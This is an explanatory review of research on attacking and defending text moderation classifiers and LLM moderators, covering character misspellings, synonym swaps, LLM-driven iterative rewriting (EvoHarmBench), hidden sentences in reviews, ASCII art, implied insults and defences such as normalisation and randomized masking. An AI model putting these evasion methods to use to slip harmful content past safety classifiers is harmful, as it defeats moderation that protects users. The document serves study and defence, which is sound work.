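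Several well-known attack methods differ mainly in how they carry out these steps. HotFlip (2018) needs white-box access. It uses the classifier's gradient, a measure of how the output responds to small changes in the input, to estimate which single-letter swap would most increase the classifier's error, without testing them all. DeepWordBug (2018) brought character edits to the black-box setting. It picks out important words and substitutes, removes, inserts or reorders letters until the classifier no longer recognises them. TextBugger (2019) combined such misspellings with replacement words and targeted commercial services as well as laboratory models.

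TextFooler (2020) replaces words with synonyms and checks that each synonym is the same part of speech as the original, which helps keep the sentence grammatical. BERT-Attack, also from 2020, gets its replacements from BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. BERT takes the rest of the sentence into account, so its suggestions usually read naturally, but they may not mean the same as the words they replace.

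### Nine sentences and Google's Perspective

Researchers have repeatedly used the same examples to test these attacks on Perspective, the toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, soon after Perspective launched, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered nine rude sentences from its demonstration website. They put a dot or spaces inside the rude words, doubled a letter or swapped two. The original sentences scored between 0.79 and 0.91, and the altered versions scored between 0.02 and 0.20.

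Perspective was fairly robust to random misspellings of rude words, so an attacker might have to try several. But a misspelling that lowered the score of one sentence usually worked in others too, so an attacker could collect the effective ones in a dictionary.

They also found the opposite weakness, where harmless text still scores high. Inserting "not" before the rude words, as in "you're not an idiot", lowered the scores by only 6 to 15 points out of 100, because the rude word affected the score far more than the "not" that reversed its meaning. Someone defending a politician against an insult could therefore get nearly the same score as the person who made it. Gröndahl and colleagues found a similar problem with swearing used for emphasis. "You are great" scored 0.03, but adding a common swear word before "great" raised the score to 0.82.

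When Gröndahl's team retested the nine altered sentences in 2018, eight scored above 0.5, evidently because Jigsaw had improved the model. The team then removed all the spaces from each original sentence and added the word "love", which left the text harder to read but still legible. All nine scores fell below 0.40, the level below which Perspective called a comment unlikely to be toxic. The table shows five of the nine.

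| Original sentence | Original, 2017 | Misspelled, 2017 | With "not", 2017 | Same misspelling, 2018 | No spaces plus "love", 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… If you think differently you're an idiot" | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| "They're stupid, it's getting warmer …" | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
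| "It's stupid and wrong" | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| "If they voted for Hilary they are idiots" | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

*Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) reports a much larger test than the one with nine sentences, using 24 toxic comments and 1,000 random alterations of each at two levels of severity. At the milder level, 18 of the 24 comments had an average toxicity score of about 0.5 or less, and at the heavier level 22 did. Comments with longer or more numerous toxic words were easier to disguise because they had more letters to corrupt. These results don't contradict the improvement Gröndahl's team saw, because many of the random alterations were far heavier than a single dot. One turned "idiots" into "i;;d-I0t_5", which some readers would have to puzzle over.

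Jigsaw later released a new model. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested it on a new set of difficult examples and still found "troubling shortcomings" in how it handled several categories of toxic language.

Perspective's trouble with negation was apparently never fixed. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) inserted "not" before the most toxic words in each of 800 comments from Jigsaw's test data. They counted all the results as non-toxic, and by that standard Perspective was right 0.3% of the time. That figure is too harsh, because many of the comments contained several insults and were still abusive with "not" in front of one or two of them. The tests may also be several years older than the paper, since the web pages it cites date from 2022 or earlier. The 2017 sentence about the idiot gives a cleaner comparison. In the newer test it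 scored 0.95 without "not" and 0.80 with it, so Perspective still called the negated version toxic.

It is hard to say which of Jigsaw's changes caused which improvement. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. When other researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Perspective also scored only the opening of a long comment, which its published documentation did not mention.

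At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. It will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, which cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can still study how it treated those. But after the shutdown they won't be able to recheck old attacks or try new ones on it.

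### When a "successful" attack changes the meaning

In the ham example, a person could see that "cheese" was the wrong replacement. An attack program that alters thousands of texts needs an automatic way to measure whether each change preserves the meaning. If that measure is too loose, the program will report successes that no reader would accept.

Human checks can be too lenient as well. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises studies that ask people how "similar" two texts are. Someone might well call "The hotel was clean" and "The hotel was closed" similar, since they differ by only one word. The paper recommends asking directly whether the change preserves the meaning, and it gives examples in which TextFooler's replacements changed it. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) used paid online raters to compare various attack methods. Most fooled the classifiers,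 but the altered texts often sounded unnatural, and often no longer clearly fit their original label.

Przybyła and colleagues built this concern into BODEGA, a set of tests for classifiers that detect propaganda, rumours, false claims and extremely partisan news. They score each altered text as

BODEGA score = decision changed (1 or 0) × similarity of meaning × similarity of spelling,

where both similarities run from 0 to 1. Like Fillies and colleagues' formula, this gives no credit for a change that evades the classifier but loses the message. BERT-Attack reversed 90% of decisions on partisan news, but its average score was 0.56, mostly because the similarity of meaning averaged only 0.63.

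A program still calculated that similarity, so the researchers also checked the 20 highest-scoring texts for each of the four tasks by hand, all from BERT-Attack against their weakest classifier. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might not apply. Eight were rumours and five were factual claims. In one of the claims, BERT-Attack had changed the release year of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987. This made the claim false, so a classifier that changed its verdict from true to false would have been right, but the test counted this as a successful attack.

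The other 66 texts kept their meaning well enough to show that the weakness is real. But these were the best-scoring examples, and the rest probably failed to keep their meaning more often.

### Attacks with fifty tries

BODEGA counts queries but does not limit them. BERT-Attack reversed 72% of decisions on single sentences containing propaganda or ordinary prose, using an average of 76 queries per text. It reversed 90% on news articles but needed an average of 910 queries for each. Another method used more than 2,600 queries for each rumour, which is more test posts than any ordinary user could submit.

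Social media companies don't publish their posting limits, but outside estimates put them at 10 to 100 posts a day. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) therefore allowed only 50 queries per text. They also designed an attack for these conditions, called TREPAT. It prompts a language model to rephrase parts of the text, for example in a more informal style, and breaks each rephrasing down into small changes such as "rise of" to "surge in". It then tries these changes one at a time and in combination, always continuing from the five versions with the lowest scores so far. A simpler version of TREPAT submits the rephrasings as they are.

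The next table shows how often each method reversed the decision of a classifier built on BERT. These figures count changes in either direction, so they can include harmless texts that the classifier began to flag.

| Type of text | Average length | BERT-Attack | TREPAT | TREPAT, simple version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda (sentences) | 24 words | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 words | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
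| Rumours (Twitter threads) | 320 words | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Partisan news articles | 709 words | 0.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-Attack failed on every news article because it first ranks the words, using one query for each. A 709-word article uses up the 50-query limit before the program has tried any replacements. When the researchers had it choose words at random instead, it succeeded on 11% of the articles. A query limit thus protects long texts much better than short ones, and most social media posts are short.

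The simple version of TREPAT reversed more decisions than the full version but preserved less of the meaning. On propaganda sentences, its texts had an average similarity in meaning to the originals of 0.54, against 0.71 for the full version. Two linguists compared the full version's texts with those of the best competing method. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's as closer to the original meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This shows that TREPAT was better than its rivals, but not how many of its texts a reader would accept.

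TREPAT still relies unrealistically on the classifier's numerical score, while a user normally learns only whether a post is up or down. The researchers kept this requirement on purpose so that nobody could use TREPAT directly against a platform. How much protection hiding the score gives is uncertain. Boucher and colleagues tested one of their attacks with and without scores on a Facebook model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The attack succeeded up to 80.0% of the time with scores and up to 79.6% with only the final label. But their program could make unlimited queries, and hiding the score probably hurts an attacker much more when only 50 queries are allowed.

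Attackers may also be able to do most of their testing without using the target classifier. If they know what data it learned from, they can train a copy and query that as often as they like, as Przybyła and colleagues note. Testing on an unrelated system sometimes works too. The invisible changes that Boucher's team found by testing Google's translation service also worked on Microsoft's, and vice versa. Ordinary users can also share the work, since once one person has risked losing a post to test a spelling, others can copy it.

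## How well do current moderation systems withstand altered text?

Current systems catch most simple misspellings. They still miss much of the text that someone has reworded repeatedly in response to the systems' decisions, arranged so that its meaning depends on how it looks, or phrased so that an insult is only implied. In tests published in 2026, the share of harmful texts that got past language models ranged from about 5% to nearly 100%, depending mainly on how the researchers altered the text.

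### More disguise, fewer readers

The formula from Fillies and colleagues multiplies the share of readers who understand a text by its chance of escaping detection. They also propose a shape for how each of these changes as the disguise gets heavier. The first altered word or two makes little difference to a moderator, the next few make a large one, and after that there is little left to gain. A logistic curve has this S shape:

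share that evades = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(d − m)))

Here d is the number of altered words, m is the midpoint, where half of the texts get through, and k sets how steep the curve is. Comprehension falls along the same kind of curve, and its midpoint is where half of the audience no longer understands the text. That midpoint is higher for people who already know the code words.

In the trial with false statements about COVID-19, the curve for code words on GPT-4o-mini had a steepness of 1.48 and a midpoint of 2.71. For four code words, it predicts that 1 / (1 + e^(−1.48 × (4 − 2.71))), or about 87%, of the statements get through. Fillies and colleagues report that 80% did. With only 20 statements, that is a difference of one or two, so the fit is reasonable. But the paper also gives a midpoint of 3.70 for the same case in another table, which lowers the prediction to 61%.

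The fitted curves also show why the fastest way to fool a moderator may be a poor way to reach readers. With one code word, about 7% of statements should evade GPT-4o-mini, and the model could restore the original word 40% of the time, for a score of 0.03 when the two rates are multiplied. With more code words, more statements evade moderation, but the model can restore almost none of the original words. Evasion rises much more slowly with abbreviations, but with five of them the curves give 70% evasion and 40% comprehension, for a score of 0.28.

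These scores are rough. Each curve rests on only six points, from zero to five altered words, and GPT-4o-mini stood in for the readers.

Misspellings were much less effective at evading detection. GPT-4o-mini flagged more than 80% of the statements even when five words in a sentence of 10 to 15 were misspelled. The older word-based classifiers failed on far lighter changes.

### Fixed tests and adaptive ones

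Most tests of moderation systems are static, meaning that researchers alter a set of texts once and count how many get through. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this kind in Chinese. Many Chinese characters consist of smaller parts, so a writer can split 加 ("add") into 力 and 口, or replace the parts with similar shapes from another script. Two people who saw the altered characters without context identified 99% of them.

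Wang and colleagues tested 12 language models on original posts and the same posts altered with unusual characters, in 176,916 comparisons. The alterations raised the share of harmful posts that the models missed by 6.1 percentage points and the share of harmless posts that they wrongly flagged by 4.7 points. When the researchers altered every character they had a substitute for, the share of harmful posts missed rose by 12.5 points.

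The models' decisions changed more than these averages show. After the text was altered, the models no longer gave the right answer in 24.3% of the cases they had originally judged correctly. Their overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because the alterations also turned some wrong answers into right ones. A user who reposts a blocked message with different characters may therefore get a different decision, even from a model whose average performance hardly changes.

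An adaptive test allows for this by letting the attacker see each decision and try again. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built one at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They started with 5,002 real posts from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. The posts included abuse, pornography, spam, promotions for gambling or fraud, and advertisements that tried to lure people to other sites. All had escaped moderation until users reported them. Most of the writers had presumably disguised their posts on purpose, since the researchers kept only those that showed signs of it.

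Jian and colleagues sorted the posts into 229 clusters with similar content and similar disguises. For each cluster, they ran up to twelve rounds of the following steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rewrites every post in the cluster according to a shared set of instructions.
2. The moderator under test decides whether to block each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. DeepSeek compares each rewrite with the original and scores, from 0 to 1, how well the harmful intent survives.
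4. DeepSeek uses the decisions, reasons and scores to revise the instructions. The new instructions replace the old ones only if they raise the cluster's average score.

A rewrite counts as a success if it gets past the moderator and scores at least 0.5 for intent. The next table compares the results with how often each moderator missed the same posts before any rewriting.

| Moderator | Missed as posted | Missed after rewriting, still readable |
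|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The moderators received the same prompts in both columns, so the average rise of 42 points comes from the rewriting. In one cluster of posts promoting gambling platforms, the moderators missed none of the originals but an average of 86% of the rewrites, a weakness that a static test of the original posts would not have revealed. Most of the rise came in the early rounds of rewriting, so an attacker would not need all twelve.

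Five of these seven models were also in Wang and colleagues' test, where altered characters raised misses by an average of only 6 points. Adaptation doesn't explain the entire gap between 6 and 42, because the tests used different posts and categories, and Jian's team could change the wording while Wang's team changed only the characters. Still, a model that handles one fixed kind of alteration fairly well may do badly against someone who keeps altering the text until it gets through.

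Smaller models, which are cheaper to run, did worse. Three small open models and their fine-tuned versions missed an average of 91.2% of the rewrites. Fine-tuning on 5,000 real posts that experts had labelled as harmful or harmless lowered one model's miss rate from 92.2% to 89.1% but slightly raised it for the other two. The posts came from a platform's ordinary moderation work, so the models probably learned to recognise disguises already in use, and the attacker could switch to others.

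### How far to trust the 80%

The 80.3% figure depends on DeepSeek's judgment that the rewrites still made sense. To check this, Jian and colleagues had people judge 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator. Of the 272 that DeepSeek had accepted as readable, people found that 228 (84%) still conveyed the harmful intent. But they found harmful intent in 128 of the 166 that DeepSeek had rejected, too. Jian and colleagues therefore call their success rate a conservative lower bound.

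That is probably right if the question is whether the intent survives at all. Counting only 84% of the accepted rewrites would lower the 80.3% to about 67%, but some of the rejected rewrites would then have to be added back. It is less certain that ordinary users would understand the rewrites, because the annotators judged whether each one preserved a message they already knew, which is easier than working out what a strange post means while scrolling past it.

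The attacker in this test also received feedback that no ordinary user gets. A cluster contained about 22 posts on average, so over twelve rounds the attacker received about 260 decisions from the moderator, each with an explanation.

A more realistic attacker might practise on one model and then post on a platform that uses another. Jian and colleagues tested this with 1,000 rewrites from each of three models. When they submitted the rewrites unchanged to a different model, between 49% and 55% got through and remained readable. Those models had missed 32% to 37% of the posts in their original form. Practising on a different model therefore helped, but less than half as much as practising on the target itself.

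The choice of rewriting model mattered even more. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek's rewrites succeeded 73.0% of the time. Those of another open model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded 39.9% of the time, barely above the 37.1% of posts that Gemini missed with no rewriting. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the rate was only 12.3%, because it refused, added warnings or made the text harmless in about four out of five cases. Part of these differences may come from the scoring, since the researchers changed the model that judged readability along with the one that did the rewriting. Even so, the 80.3% figure depends on the attacker used, and the same moderators would have looked much safer against a weaker one.

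Results can also depend on the choice of texts. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2025 experiment in which Shen and colleagues used TextFooler and similar programs to disguise hate speech written by language models. The old attacks still worked on dedicated hate-speech classifiers, and replacing whole words still worked best. But six of the original 120 test sentences needed no disguise, because OpenAI's moderation service already scored them below the threshold used to judge the attacks. On a new random sample of 120, success rates were about 6 points lower on average. Becker and colleagues found OpenAI's newer moderation model slightly more robust than its predecessor, but a slight improvement is hard to measure when the choice of sentences alone can change success rates by about 6 points.

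### Text that has to be seen

Some disguises depend on how text looks on the screen. In *Read Over the Lines* (2024), Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi tested ASCII art, in which characters are arranged to form large letters. They wrote 26 toxic phrases in 269 ASCII-art fonts and gave them to ten language models. None of the models could read any of the phrases, and they often guessed "hello". Three dedicated toxicity detectors, including Perspective, also missed all of them.

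Words drawn as pictures take up a lot of space and look odd in a comment thread. Yang and colleagues used a less conspicuous method and hid short harmful sentences in friendly reviews of things such as hotels and films. Features such as spacing, emphasis and position on the page made the hidden sentence stand out to readers, but the moderation system received its words scattered among the harmless ones.

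Unlike most researchers in this field, Yang and colleagues tested comprehension with people. A first group of 120 compared different designs and indicated which made the hidden sentence easier to recognise. A second group of 250 then read samples of the best designs and typed out any harmful words they found. For the most readable design, 92% of readers recognised the harmful content. In a separate check using only harmless text, people wrongly reported harmful content only about 3% of the time, so false reports do not explain the 92%.

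The next table shows how often six moderation systems flagged the harmful sentences in their original form, after one attempt with the top design, and after three older attacks that change characters or words. Ranges in the first two columns cover five categories of harm, including hate and violence, and those in the last column cover the three attacks.

| Moderator | Original text flagged | Flagged with new layout | Flagged after older attacks |
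|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% | 90–92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% | 92–95% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 78–97% | 0–3% | 81–82% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% | 77–78% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% | 66–67% |
| Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% | 67–68% |

No moderator flagged more than 17% of the rearranged texts in any category. With up to three attempts per text, detection fell below 1%. The older attacks got past the 13 moderators in the full comparison between 5% and 63% of the time. These figures overstate the older attacks' effect because they include texts the moderators would have missed anyway. Perspective let through about a third of the texts after the older attacks, but it had already missed 6% to 38% of the originals, depending on the category, so the attacks may have added only a few percentage points.

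The same problem hardly affects the results for layout. GPT-4o caught nearly all the original sentences and almost none of the rearranged ones, but layout caused only part of this drop. Mixing the harmful words into a harmless review, with no visual emphasis, got about 70% of texts past Perspective, and adding visual cues raised this to 99%. The surrounding review therefore accounted for much of the evasion, much as "good words" helped spammers get past filters. The visual emphasis also helped readers find the message.

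The 92% recognition rate comes from people who knew they were looking for harmful language. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may have made participants more alert than in everyday use. Someone skimming hotel reviews might notice a few highlighted words and never put them together. Someone who received the text as a direct reply, or had seen the trick before, would have more reason to look closely. The attack also needs a platform that keeps the formatting. Some sites don't allow highlighting, but Yang's team found designs that worked without it.

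### Insults without a forbidden word

Most of the changes described so far keep the offensive words in some form. A writer can also omit them and imply the insult, as in "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain". *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares implied insults with altered spelling in Chinese.

The researchers first trained a language model to write hostile replies to online discussions. Then they trained it further to make the hostility less direct, rewarding replies that GPT-4o-mini labelled as safe and that a language model judged to be natural, indirect and still harmful. Finally, other models disguised these replies with similar-sounding characters, swapped characters, traditional Chinese characters or emojis. At each stage, they counted only replies that a separate check had found to be toxic.

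Seven moderation systems missed an average of 59.5% of the first set of replies. Making the replies less direct raised the miss rate by 8.85 percentage points, to 68.4%. Disguising the words as well added only 1.1 points and made the text noticeably less natural to read. Human raters scored the disguised replies 3.59 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.20 for the indirect replies and 3.95 for the first set.

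Implied meaning seems harder for moderators to catch than disguised words, but the comparison favours this result in two ways. The indirect replies came from a model that had learned from a moderator's decisions, while the models that disguised the words had only copied examples of existing disguises. The disguise was also applied last, when the moderators were already missing two thirds of the texts, so there were fewer left for it to get past them. A fairer test would apply each change separately to the same direct insults and give the models making them the same chance to learn from a moderator's decisions.

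Sarcasm was especially difficult. GPT-5.4 missed 60% of replies based on sarcastic posts, and 83% once the hostility became less direct. A sarcastic remark may contain only praise, so a moderator needs information about the target or the conversation to recognize the insult. In this test, the moderators received only the reply, without the surrounding discussion. A platform could provide that context, which might prevent some of the misses.

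The commercial moderation services from Tencent and Baidu missed more than 91% of the final texts, while GPT-5.4 missed 69% and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, missed 47%. But Qwen3-8B was among the weakest moderators in Jian and colleagues' test, where it missed 93% of rewritten abuse and GPT-5.5 missed 47%. The two teams used different texts and instructions, and neither measured false positives. A model that flags almost anything rude will appear to perform well in a test that contains only harmful texts. Judging which model moderates better would also require knowing how many harmless posts each would block.

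Evidence from real communities also suggests that people disguise toxic text with much more than altered spelling. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examines posts on the Chinese platform Weibo about otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. Nearly 40% of the toxic passages were disguised in some way. Slang and memes specific to the community appeared in 26% of all toxic passages, so passages disguised only by changing characters must have been less common.

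The disguised posts drew an average of 27 comments, compared with 8 for openly toxic ones. Disguise may help a post spread, but Weibo may also have removed many open insults before they could attract comments, and the people who know a community's slang are probably its most active members. Whatever the reason, the toxic posts with the most comments were often the ones hardest for a filter to detect.

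### What a platform has besides a text classifier

All these tests measure how well a moderator can judge a message from its text alone. A platform can also see who posted it, how old the account is, how many of the account's posts moderators have removed and whether it is sending the same link to hundreds of people. A gambling advertiser can keep rewording a message, but every version still has to lead customers to the gambling site.

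Penalties for repeated violations make a classifier's misses less useful to an attacker. Suppose a platform closes an account after three flagged posts, and each post has the same chance of getting through. If the classifier misses 38% of posts, as the leading models did in Jian and colleagues' test before the text was rewritten, the account will publish about two forbidden posts on average before it closes. If the classifier misses 80%, the average is twelve. The penalty limits the damage in both cases, but roughly doubling the miss rate still gives the attacker about six times as many posts. The protection also depends on how hard it is to open new accounts, because an attacker who can do so easily can start again.

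Users can catch posts that classifiers miss, as they did with the 5,002 posts in EvoHarmBench, which the researchers had only because people had reported them. But a report comes after somebody has seen the post, which is too late for the target of a threat. It may never come if everyone who understands the post agrees with it, as in a closed group of extremists. A human reviewer can read a layout that a language model can't, but only if something sends the post to a person. Yang and colleagues point out that repeated attempts may trigger human review, posting limits or account restrictions, which is why they gave so much weight to attacks that work the first time.

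These studies also don't test the strongest current models. The newest they include are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Yang and colleagues' results come from systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which are now several generations old. Language models already read odd spellings fairly well, and newer ones will probably do better. Their performance on altered layout is harder to predict, because it depends partly on whether a platform gives the model an image of the post or only its text.

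The strongest models may be too expensive for a platform that checks millions of posts a day, so the results for small models and dedicated classifiers may better reflect the filters people actually face than the results for leading models. An attacker has fewer posts to process and can afford a better model for each. GPT-5.5's refusals limited the attacker most in Jian and colleagues' comparison, but people can avoid this by choosing an open model that refuses less often.

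## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Converting odd characters to ordinary ones before classification is the least demanding defence and one of the most reliable. But it works only on tricks the operator has anticipated, and it doesn't catch new code words. Other defences cover more kinds of change, but they make more mistakes on ordinary posts, need more computing or create more work for human reviewers.

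### Cleaning up the characters

Normalisation converts unusual characters and spellings to a standard form before the text reaches the classifier. On the vegetarian forum, it would replace a Cyrillic "а" with the Latin letter, remove the spaces from "h a m" and change "h4m" back to "ham".

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested this on a Polish classifier that checks text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They altered 520 prompts in six ways and counted how many of the classifier's decisions changed with and without the clean-up program.

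| Alteration | Decisions changed, no clean-up | Decisions changed, with clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 5.5% | 0% |
| Digits in place of letters | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Polish accents removed | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy mix of alterations | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Using the program did not require retraining the classifier. But the researchers wrote both the alterations and the program that reversed them, and had already trained the classifier on three of the six kinds of alteration. They acknowledge that the test does not cover an attacker who adapts. Even a heavy mix of known alterations kept more than half of its effect on the classifier.

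At best, normalisation leads the classifier to make the same decision on an altered post as on its plain version, and that decision may be wrong. At the settings used here, the classifier had a false positive rate of 58% on a separate Polish test of hate speech.

Converting look-alike characters back to ordinary letters doesn't help with code words, such as "rice" used to mean money in Chinese, because every character is already ordinary. It can also damage text in other languages. The Russian word "сор" (litter) consists entirely of letters that look Latin, so a careless program would turn it into "cop". Converting only words that mix two alphabets avoids this, but then users can evade the filter by writing a whole word in look-alikes. Górski and colleagues chose not to restore missing Polish accents because the altered spelling doesn't show which word was meant. For example, "sad" could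 be the word for an orchard or a misspelling of "sąd" (court).

### Spelling correction

A spelling corrector guesses the intended word instead of following fixed rules. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, placed one in front of a BERT classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Their corrector uses a word's first and last letters and the words around it but ignores the order of the middle letters, so "sausgae" and "sausage" are identical inputs in the same context.

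The attack program tried each permitted one-letter edit to a review until one made the classifier misjudge it. One edit cut the classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and a second cut it to 24.6%. With the corrector in place, accuracy was 75.0% after one edit and 68.0% after two. People still recognised the original opinion in 48 of 50 altered reviews.

The corrector also needs a rule for words it doesn't recognise. Pruthi and colleagues tried leaving them alone, passing them to a second corrector trained on more text, and replacing them with a neutral word such as "a". The second corrector recovered the most words, but the neutral word gave the best protection because it turns many different misspellings into the same input, which leaves an attacker fewer variations to try.

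That rule suits film reviews, where several words usually reveal the writer's opinion. It would be less useful on the vegetarian forum, where it might change "Selling smoked h4m" to "Selling smoked a", removing the reference to ham that the classifier needs to detect.

Some misspellings are also real words. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, give the example of "duck", which can be a bird or a disguised swear word. A corrector that processes each word separately can't distinguish the two uses.

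### Models that read characters

Another option is to use a model without a fixed vocabulary, which can process any spelling. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes one that Jigsaw added to Perspective in December 2021 to support ten more languages. It works on bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and learns how to group them in runs of up to four.

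Lees and colleagues replaced up to half of the letters in English comments with substitutes such as "4" or "@" for "a". Every model got worse as they replaced more letters, but the byte-based model performed best at every level. After extra training on comments with 30% of their letters replaced, it performed as well on such comments as it had on the originals. A model with subword tokens still fell 2.1 points short of its original performance after the same training.

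Pruthi and colleagues found the opposite, that a character-based classifier was more vulnerable than a word-based one. One well-chosen edit cut the character-based classifier's accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6%, and the word-based one's from 79.2% to 58.6%. The results probably differ because Lees and colleagues altered letters at random, while Pruthi's program searched for the most damaging edit. A word-based classifier treats most misspellings as the same "unknown" item, but a character-based one treats each as a different input, which gives a search more chances to find one that works.

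Character-based models therefore probably help against ordinary users, who copy an altered spelling or make one up, but may do worse against someone who can test hundreds of versions.

### Training on altered text

In adversarial training, the operator alters some training examples but keeps their correct labels, so the classifier learns to recognise altered text. Another version, which *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) calls the white-box setting, builds the alterations into the training objective of a specific model.

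Kurita and colleagues tested defences on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They scrambled or misspelled words associated with toxicity, or inserted look-alike letters into them, and repeated harmless phrases at the end of comments. A BERT classifier caught 91.4% of the toxic comments in their original form but only 60.4% after these changes. Training on similar changes raised this to 76.5%. Averaging the classifier's predictions with those of a second model, built to undo such changes, raised it to 79.9%.

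Kurita and colleagues used the same kinds of change and the same list of toxic words in training and testing, and they point out that a real attacker can easily choose other words. When Pruthi's team trained BERT on misspellings and then ran the attack program again, accuracy rose only from 45.8% to 47.0%. The program could pick words whose misspellings the model had not learned. Training on real disguised posts isn't necessarily better, since fine-tuning on them in EvoHarmBench improved only one of the three models.

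Combining several classifiers makes an attack harder if their weaknesses differ, but classifiers often share weaknesses. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which texts altered to fool one classifier also fooled a second 85% of the time and a third 90% of the time.

### Rephrasing the post, or reading it as a picture

Chai and colleagues propose having a language model rephrase each post several times. A classifier then scores the original and all the new versions, and the operator uses the average:

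average score = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_N) / (N + 1),

where p₀ is the score of the post as written and the others are the scores of its N rephrasings. Suppose an altered insult scores 0.30, below a threshold of 0.50, and four rephrasings score 0.80, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.60. The average is 0.66, so the classifier flags the post. The attacker has tested one wording and can't control the others.

Their full system, which also combines several classifiers and uses adversarial training, improved detection in tests on hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. The researchers used LLaMA, an open model, because many advanced models limit how they respond to harmful text.

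The rephrasing model still has to recognise the disguised meaning. If it takes "rice" literally, every new version will be about food, and averaging the results won't correct the mistake. GPT-4o-mini usually failed to restore the code words in the COVID-19 statements. Rephrasing can also add a hostile meaning the writer didn't intend.

An operator can instead turn the post into an image and have software read the words from it, as Zhao did with the captions on film recaps. Invisible characters then disappear, letters stored in a scrambled order are read in the order they appear on screen, and a Cyrillic "а" is usually read as a Latin one. This requires no list of suspicious characters. But the conversion leaves "h4m" and "gammon" unchanged, and the software can misread ordinary words. An image also preserves the post's layout, but a model would still have to join the emphasised words of a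 hidden message into a sentence.

### A guarantee from random masking

A defence that has survived every known attack may still fail against the next one. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's decision. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, obtain one by hiding words at random:

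1. Make many copies of the post, and in each one hide all but a few randomly chosen words.
2. Have the classifier label every copy.
3. Give the post the label that most copies received.

Suppose a post has 20 words and each copy keeps two of them. There are 190 possible pairs, so the operator can classify all 190 copies and use the majority label. The classifier labels 133 of them (70%) "toxic". If an attacker then replaces one word, only the 19 copies containing that word are affected. Even if all 19 switch from "toxic" to "harmless", 114 copies are still labelled "toxic". That is still a majority, so the decision stays the same whatever the new word is.

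In general, if a post has n words, each copy keeps k and the attacker replaces d, the share of copies containing at least one replaced word is

1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The next table applies this to the 20-word post.

| Words replaced | Copies affected | Share of copies | Lowest possible "toxic" vote | Decision guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
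| 1 | 19 | 0.100 | 0.600 | Yes |
| 2 | 37 | 0.195 | 0.505 | Yes, just |
| 3 | 54 | 0.284 | 0.416 | No |

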